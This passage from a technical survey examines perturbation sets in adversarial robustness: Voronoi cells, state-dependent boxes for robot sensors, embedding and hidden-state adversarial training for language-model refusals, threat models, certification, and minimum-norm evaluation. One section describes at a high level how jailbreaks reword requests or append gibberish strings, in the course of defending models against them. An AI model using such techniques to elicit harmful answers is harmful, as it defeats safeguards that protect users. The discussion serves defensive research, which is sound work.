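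The label assumption depends on the people who assembled the pairs. If both photographs show the same room, the label carries over, and nobody has to guess a distance to the true boundary. This supports the assumption better than any fixed radius in pixel space does. But it covers only the observed pairs, and the attack searches the whole ball of codes for the most damaging one. That code may lie where the encoder never placed a real pair, and the generator may turn it into a smeared image that nobody could identify. A generator can also learn a rare mistake in the data, such as a pair that shows two different objects. The set offers no protection against kinds of change that the pairs leave out.

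### Voronoi cells

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) derives the perturbation set from the training data and needs no radius. Each training example's set contains all inputs closer to it than to any training example of another class. An ordinary Voronoi cell contains the inputs closer to one example than to any other. This version ignores other examples of the same class, so cells can overlap within a class but can only share a boundary between classes.

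In the l_2 norm, each condition has a simple form. For a training image x′ of another class, x + δ must satisfy

2 δ·(x′ − x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The perturbation may go at most halfway towards any training image x′ of another class, however far it goes in other directions. A CIFAR-10 training image has 45,000 such conditions, one for each x′, but checking only those for the nearest images can save time.

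In the earlier example, the training points are at −0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, and the true boundary is at 0. The cell of the point at −0.05 contains every negative number, the cell of the point at 0.05 contains every positive number, and the cell of the point at 0.5 contains every number above 0.225. Each point's label is correct throughout its cell, and a flexible classifier that labels the numbers from 0.1 to 0.45 negative has a high loss. Balls with a common radius missed this error because the radius had to stay below 0.05.

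The result is so good because the two nearest points happen to be equally far from the true boundary. With training points at −0.95 and 0.05, the cells would repeat the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistake between −0.45 and 0. Which labels carry over depends on the l_2 distance and the location of the examples, and these are weak evidence of a photograph's correct label. The distances that Risse and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 imply that every cell in their sample contains an l_2 ball of radius 1.8, more than three times the standard budget.

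The cells also have no outer limit apart from the range of valid pixel values. Ties aside, every possible image lies in the cell of its nearest training image. This includes uniform grey and random noise, which a network should not have to assign to any particular class. Voronoi cells avoid the contradiction that Mądry and colleagues saw in l_∞ radii above 0.5, since they assign the grey image to only one class, but that doesn't make the label correct. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reported a marked improvement in robustness on MNIST, where examples of a class lie close together, and results on CIFAR-10 that were competitive with existing methods but no better.

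### Sensor readings in reinforcement learning

An image's coordinates all measure the same kind of quantity, but a robot's sensor readings can include height, angle and speed, so using a single radius for all of them is hard to justify. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action based on the current state, such as the position and speed of each joint, and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. An attacker who alters the sensor readings makes the policy act on a false state, while the robot still moves from its true state.

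*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) shows that errors of the same size can harm Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 readings, much more in some readings than in others. Hopper's average total reward was 3,548 without interference. Adding 0.2 to the height reading lowered it to 2,169, while adding 0.2 to the torso angle resulted in 3,576. An error of 0.4 in the torso angle also did no harm, but the same error in the torso's rate of rotation cut the reward to 415.

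They therefore replace the l_∞ ball with a box whose width depends on both the reading and the state. Its size follows from a tolerance β, the amount of return (total reward with later rewards counted less) that the tester is willing to lose. Ideally, the box would be the largest for which no attack costs more than β. That problem is intractable, so they approximate the loss near each state and obtain

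r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s),

where r_i(s) is the largest allowed change to reading i in state s. The term g_i is the rate at which a small error in that reading makes the policy's actions worse, and M_i describes how quickly the damage grows with larger errors. The constant κ is the same for all readings and states and increases with β. Suppose κ is 0.5. A reading with |g| = 0.1 and M = 2 may change by 0.2, while one with |g| = 0.4 and M = 4 may change by only 0.025.

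The resulting sets made different policies easier to compare. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, perturbations within an l_∞ radius of 0.2 reduced an ordinary policy's return by up to 399 points out of 422, but that of a policy trained for robustness by only 12 out of 349. With the new sets at a tolerance of 40, the losses were 34 and 22. Over 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance, the largest loss stayed within the tolerance β in 77% and within 1.25β in 85%. Some losses were far above the tolerance, including losses of about 128 at a tolerance of 40. The discounting also hides late failures. One Hopper policy lost at most 22 points of return at that tolerance, yet an attack halved its undiscounted reward, because falling over late in an episode barely affects the discounted return.

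No person labels anything here, but the label assumption holds automatically in one respect, because the attack changes only the reading and not the best action for the robot's true state. There is still a problem when two states that need different actions have overlapping boxes. If the reading falls in the overlap, a policy that sees only that reading can't tell which state it is in, just as no classifier can be correct everywhere in two overlapping balls with different labels.

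The policy's weaknesses determine the size of the box, so the method is circular in the same way as adaptive radii. The boxes are narrow where the policy is fragile, even if real sensors make larger errors there. The box sizes are useful information about the policy in testing, but training with them could leave the policy's worst faults uncorrected. Chen and colleagues use the sets only for testing and leave open how they would affect training.

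### Embeddings and hidden states in language models

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table. An attacker who types text can swap one token for another but can't shift an embedding slightly, say by 0.01. Searching for harmful token sequences is slow because gradients only suggest which swaps might work, so the attacker has to try many of them.

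*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) avoids that search by perturbing the embeddings directly. The training examples are harmful requests that the model should refuse. The inner search adds a bounded vector to the embeddings and adjusts it by gradient steps to make a harmful answer more likely. The trainer then updates the weights to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. One version also trains on ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Although the training used no attacks with real text, it made the five models tested, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, substantially more resistant to such attacks.

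For images, the radius was originally a limit on what people could see. That limit doesn't carry over to embeddings, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no token and so can't be read. The size of ε is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the model's vectors. Doubling all of a model's internal vectors and adjusting its weights to compensate can leave its behaviour unchanged, but the same ε then covers only half as much relative to the distances between tokens. A radius below half the distance to the nearest other token would keep the original token closest, but the distance between two embeddings is a poor guide to the difference in meaning, and a text attack that rewrites the whole request moves much farther than that. In practice, developers use ε to set the strength of training, and choose it by testing how many text attacks still succeed and how many harmless requests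 the model refuses.

The people who compile the list of harmful requests also supply the label, which in this setting is the desired behaviour. Training assumes that the model should refuse every point in the ball around a harmful request. However, a request to kill a neighbour and a request to kill a frozen program differ in only a few tokens. If the ball around the first contains the embeddings of the second, training teaches the model to refuse a harmless question. Because such cases are readable text, a developer can search for them by checking which real tokens fall inside the ball. Points between tokens have no true label, so refusing there is a problem only if it harms the model's responses to real text.

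A norm ball can also leave out text attacks that work. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) found that training on continuous perturbations alone misses some of the weaknesses that real prompts exploit, and combined these perturbations with rewritten versions of the harmful requests. The share of requests on which at least one attack in the paper's collection succeeded was below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. A person can also read the rewritten requests and confirm that they are still harmful, which isn't possible with perturbations in the ball.

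In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) move further from the text by perturbing hidden states, the vectors that the model computes in its intermediate layers. A small change there can correspond to a large change in wording, so the ball may include the effects of attacks that nobody has written yet. It may also include states that no text could produce, and training against those wastes effort. Checking whether the label still applies is even harder, because there is no table of tokens to compare hidden states with. If a perturbation turns the representation of a harmful request into that of a harmless one, training still teaches the model to refuse, and the mistake shows up only later, when the model refuses reasonable questions.

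## Whether norm balls describe real attackers

Nearly all the perturbation sets so far surround a given input, such as a photograph or a sensor reading, which the attacker then alters. Many real attackers have no such starting point. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that defences against small perturbations had mostly addressed abstract games with no link to a specific security problem. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

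| The attacker may submit | Example | Does a norm ball describe this? |
|---|---|---|
| a given input with an undetectable change | no compelling case found | partly, if the radius is small |
| a given input with its content preserved | a pirated boxing match that must slip past a copyright filter | no, since viewers accept cropping |
| anything that looks like a normal input | a disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards | no |
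| anything that carries certain content | spam, malware, prohibited images | no |
| anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | no |

The first row most closely matches the usual threat model. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers had to make an undetectable change. Subtlety often helps, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one or start from a different image.

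### Two attackers

Suppose someone wants to get a prohibited image past a social network's automatic filter. The attacker can choose any such image and crop it, add a border or draw lines across it, as long as people who see the upload still recognize the prohibited content. No norm ball describes these options, because there is no fixed image to put at its centre and the changes can be very large. People who try to get dangerous answers from a chatbot are similarly free to reword the request or append a string of gibberish, as in an attack on ChatGPT that Mangal and colleagues describe.

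Gilmer and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an l_∞ radius of 0.3. They changed the background freely but left every pixel within two steps of a pen stroke untouched. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a single line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries per digit to cause an error. A larger training radius would not have helped, because a ball big enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain other digits.

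Now suppose the attacker must leave an existing image looking unchanged. For example, someone might post a portrait and want face recognition to fail without friends noticing any difference. (Dai and colleagues mention evading face-recognition surveillance as a beneficial use of adversarial examples.) A small norm ball contains only changes that nobody can see, so it describes some of this attacker's options but leaves out others. Most viewers wouldn't notice if the whole portrait shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change colour values along a sharp edge by 100 grey levels or more.

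For this attacker, a successful attack inside a small ball reveals a real weakness, but a failed one does not show that the network is safe. The ball can also overstate an attacker's power. As Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes the attacker controls every input value, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only part of the camera's image.

Attackers may not need to fool the classifier. A common example in the literature is a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

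### Attackers who change nothing

An attacker who can choose the starting image can also submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training makes the attack easier whenever it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The record adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about one in 16 unaltered test images, compared with one in 200 for the best ordinary network.

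Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. He notes that some errors matter more than others because attackers can find them reliably and reuse them against other networks. He would choose between networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Assume that the best ordinary network fails on every attacked image, and that the record network keeps its 73.71% robust accuracy. The record network then makes fewer errors overall if attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs:

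5.82 × (1 − q) = 73.71 × q, so q ≈ 0.073.

The 5.82 is the percentage-point difference in clean accuracy. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within 8/255, so 73.71% is the wrong figure to use if they submit inputs without that limit.

### What a certificate proves

Mangal and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still defend norm balls, mainly because they make proofs possible. A certifier is an algorithm that tries to prove that a classifier gives the same answer at every point in the ball of radius ε around an input. It is sound if it never approves an input for which this is false. If it doesn't approve an input, it may have found an adversarial example, or it may have failed to find a proof. Some certifiers always find one or the other, but they are too slow for large networks.

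One fast method uses a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change. If the highest output exceeds the next highest by Δ, and this gap can shrink by at most K for each unit of distance the input moves, then the prediction cannot change within a distance of Δ/K. With a gap of 1.2 and K = 4, the certified distance is 0.3. The check fails at a radius of 0.5, although the network may still be robust there. The method therefore works best when developers train the network to keep K small and easy to calculate.

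Verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so no future attack within the ball can reduce it, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. However, the guarantees cover only small perturbations. Mangal and colleagues chart progress at an l_2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is less than a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

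A deployed system can also run the certifier on each input and decline to answer if the check fails. If the check passes, the system would have given the same answer for any original within ε of the received image. This guarantee means little against someone uploading a prohibited image of their own choice, because there is no original to protect and a filter can be wrong about the image and all its neighbours. An attacker can also disrupt the system by deliberately sending images that fail the check.

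### Testing the defence of norm balls

A norm ball is a precise specification, since anyone can check whether two images are within 8/255 of each other, but nobody has a formula for whether they show the same thing. Mangal and colleagues argue that a second network can't replace the missing formula, because an attacker might fool both networks at once and any proof that relied on the second would be unsound. They add that norm-ball methods can handle some other changes. Rotations of an image don't form a norm ball in pixel space, but a limit on the angle is an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball that certifiers can work with.

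These are good reasons to prefer a norm ball when the goal is a proof, but the proof covers only the network's answer. Mangal and colleagues also prove that accuracy under any attack within the ball is at least the verified robust accuracy, and this result needs the label assumption. They state the assumption openly and call it mild, citing the distances between images that Yang and colleagues measured. However, those distances show only that the balls don't overlap.

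The grey-value example shows how the guarantee can fail. People call values of 0.5 and above "light", and the input is 0.6. A network that classifies everything from 0.48 to 0.72 as "light" is correct at 0.6 and is certified at ε = 0.12. An attacker can still move the input to 0.49, where the certified prediction is wrong. On this input, verified robust accuracy is 100% and accuracy under attack is 0%. The certified MNIST network had the same fault when it kept its prediction while people saw a new digit.

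Shared rules also make results comparable. Gilmer and colleagues come closer to this argument than the 2023 defence does. They see the many papers using l_p norms as evidence that measurable rules help a field grow. But results are comparable only under the same norm and radius, and changing either can change a ranking.

The last argument is that robustness to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for any wider robustness. This follows logically if ε is smaller than ε*(x), because the true label is then constant in the ball, and a classifier that always agrees with people must be constant there too. A classifier that fails inside the ball can't be robust to any larger set of harmless changes that contains the ball. There is also some evidence of a practical link. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under small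 adversarial changes and errors under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon, so progress on one should help with the other.

If ε exceeds ε*(x), a classifier that always agrees with people has to change its answer somewhere in the ball, so it fails the robustness test at x even though its answers are right. When ε is small enough to avoid this, robustness is a minimum requirement, and meeting it is little evidence of how the classifier handles the larger changes that most attackers can make.

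### When protection carries over to another attack

Researchers disagree about how much norm-ball training helps against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best l_p defences seemed not to generalize, while Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which they did. The theory of Dai and colleagues, introduced earlier for perceptual training, gives a condition for when to expect it. Let S be the perturbation set used in training and T a larger set that the attacker uses. The loss under the new attack exceeds the measured training loss by

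(loss on T − loss on S) + (loss on S − training loss on S).

The second bracket is the usual gap between new images and training images. For the first, Dai and colleagues use the variation V, their measure of how much the network's features differ within a set. If the remaining layers and the loss function magnify feature differences by at most a factor c, then

loss on T − loss on S ≤ c × V(T).

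A developer can measure only V(S), so training on S helps only if some function s satisfies V(T) ≤ s(V(S)) for every network under consideration. Dai and colleagues call s an expansion function. It must rise with V(S) and approach zero as V(S) does, so reducing variation on the training set S also lowers the upper bound on V(T), the variation on the attacker's set.

Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for l_p balls when the features are a well-behaved linear function of the input. For deep networks they could only look for one, using 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each training norm. When S was the l_∞ ball of radius 8/255 and T added an l_2 ball of radius 0.5, V(T) was never larger than V(S). When S was the l_2 ball alone and T was both balls together, V(T) could be 16 times as large as V(S). Low variation under l_2 is therefore a much weaker guarantee of low variation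 under l_∞ than l_∞ is for l_2.

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without a penalty on variation. In the last five columns of the table, an image counts as correct only if the network also classifies it correctly under the attack used in training.

| Training | Clean | Training attack | l_∞, 12/255 | l_2, 1 | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
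| l_∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| l_∞ with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| l_2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| l_2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

These results give some support to both sides of the disagreement. After ordinary l_∞ training, recolouring caused no errors beyond those of the training attack, but spatial distortion caused errors on nearly every image. The penalty helped, but it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points for the l_∞ network and 3 for the l_2 network, and at least one attack still succeeded on about seven images in eight.

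Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds can be too loose to predict the loss under a new attack. The theory also scores every point in T by the original label, so the label assumption must hold on a larger set than before. It is little help against the prohibited upload, where the attacker can also choose the starting image.

### Measuring the distance instead of pass or fail

A test at one radius records only whether an attack succeeded within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

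minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

This is close to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, except that any wrong label will do. For each radius, an evaluator can then plot the share of images whose distance is greater, which gives robust accuracy at every radius at once. Suppose two networks change their answers on the same five images at these distances, in grey levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Robust at 8 | Robust at 12 |
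|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network B | 3 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A leaderboard at 8/255 would put A first, and one at 12/255 would put B first.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for 30 published defences under four norms. No single attack finds the smallest perturbation every time, so they ran several and kept the shortest distance for each image. One attack adapts PGD by shrinking the radius after a success and enlarging it after a failure. A greedy algorithm divided a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks, according to how much each improved the result.

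Rankings depended heavily on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack over a range of l_2 radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under l_∞, however, they found only one pair of networks that swapped order beyond the standard radius, and that was on ImageNet. The choice of norm made a larger difference, as three of their CIFAR-10 networks show:

| Trained against | l_∞, 8/255 | l_2, 0.5 | l_1, 12 |
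|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| l_1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| l_1, l_2 and l_∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

The networks differ in size and training data, so the table isn't a fair test of the training methods. But the l_∞ column alone gives no sign that the first network fails on nine images in ten under l_1.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports the same weakness using a testing framework that runs attacks under several norms and records the worst result. For ten l_∞-trained networks, average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than under l_∞ alone, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The abstract mistakenly gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst, which is 11.2 points. The size of these drops depends on the fixed radii Talluri chose for each norm.

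This is weaker evidence than the July paper because it is a preprint by one independent researcher. The framework also has a fast check meant to warn when a network's gradients mislead attacks. The check flagged two of the ten networks, but these were also the two least robust, so it may simply be detecting low robustness.

Like AutoAttack, minimum-norm attacks can overestimate robustness. The distance they find is only an upper bound, because a better search might find a shorter one. A developer can still stop early if a quick search puts a new network's curve below the measured curve of an old one, since a longer search of the new network can only lower its curve further. At the standard l_∞ radius, AutoAttack remained stronger than the new ensemble by an average of 0.2 points. The ensemble can also overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients are uninformative, because all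 its attacks use gradients.

### Why a longer distance is not always better

Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing a radius by using the area under the curve, which equals the average distance. They divide this area by that of an imaginary network that has the longest distance found for each image. In the five-image example, A averages 9.8 grey levels, B averages 13.6 and the imaginary network averages 15.4, so A scores 64% and B scores 88%.

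Much of B's lead comes from image 5, where its answer stays the same for changes of up to 25 grey levels. If people start to see a different object in that image after a change of 12, B keeps its old answer after the correct answer has changed, so it has an invariance adversarial example. The ideal distance for any image is ε*(x), but the score keeps rising beyond it. Li and Spratling's CIFAR-10 network would therefore score higher for keeping its prediction on some images until people could see nothing meaningful in them.

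Minimum-norm evaluation thus does not require picking one test radius, but it still defines success by the original label. It makes checking that label more practical because the search returns only one perturbed image for each original. For a sample the size of Scionis and colleagues', people would have to label 1,000 images per network and norm. The network has made a real error if people still see the original object, but it was right to change its answer if they agree with the new one. This labeling would not reveal the images on which people change their answer before the network does. Finding them requires searching for perturbations that change what people see, as Tramèr and colleagues did by editing digits by hand.
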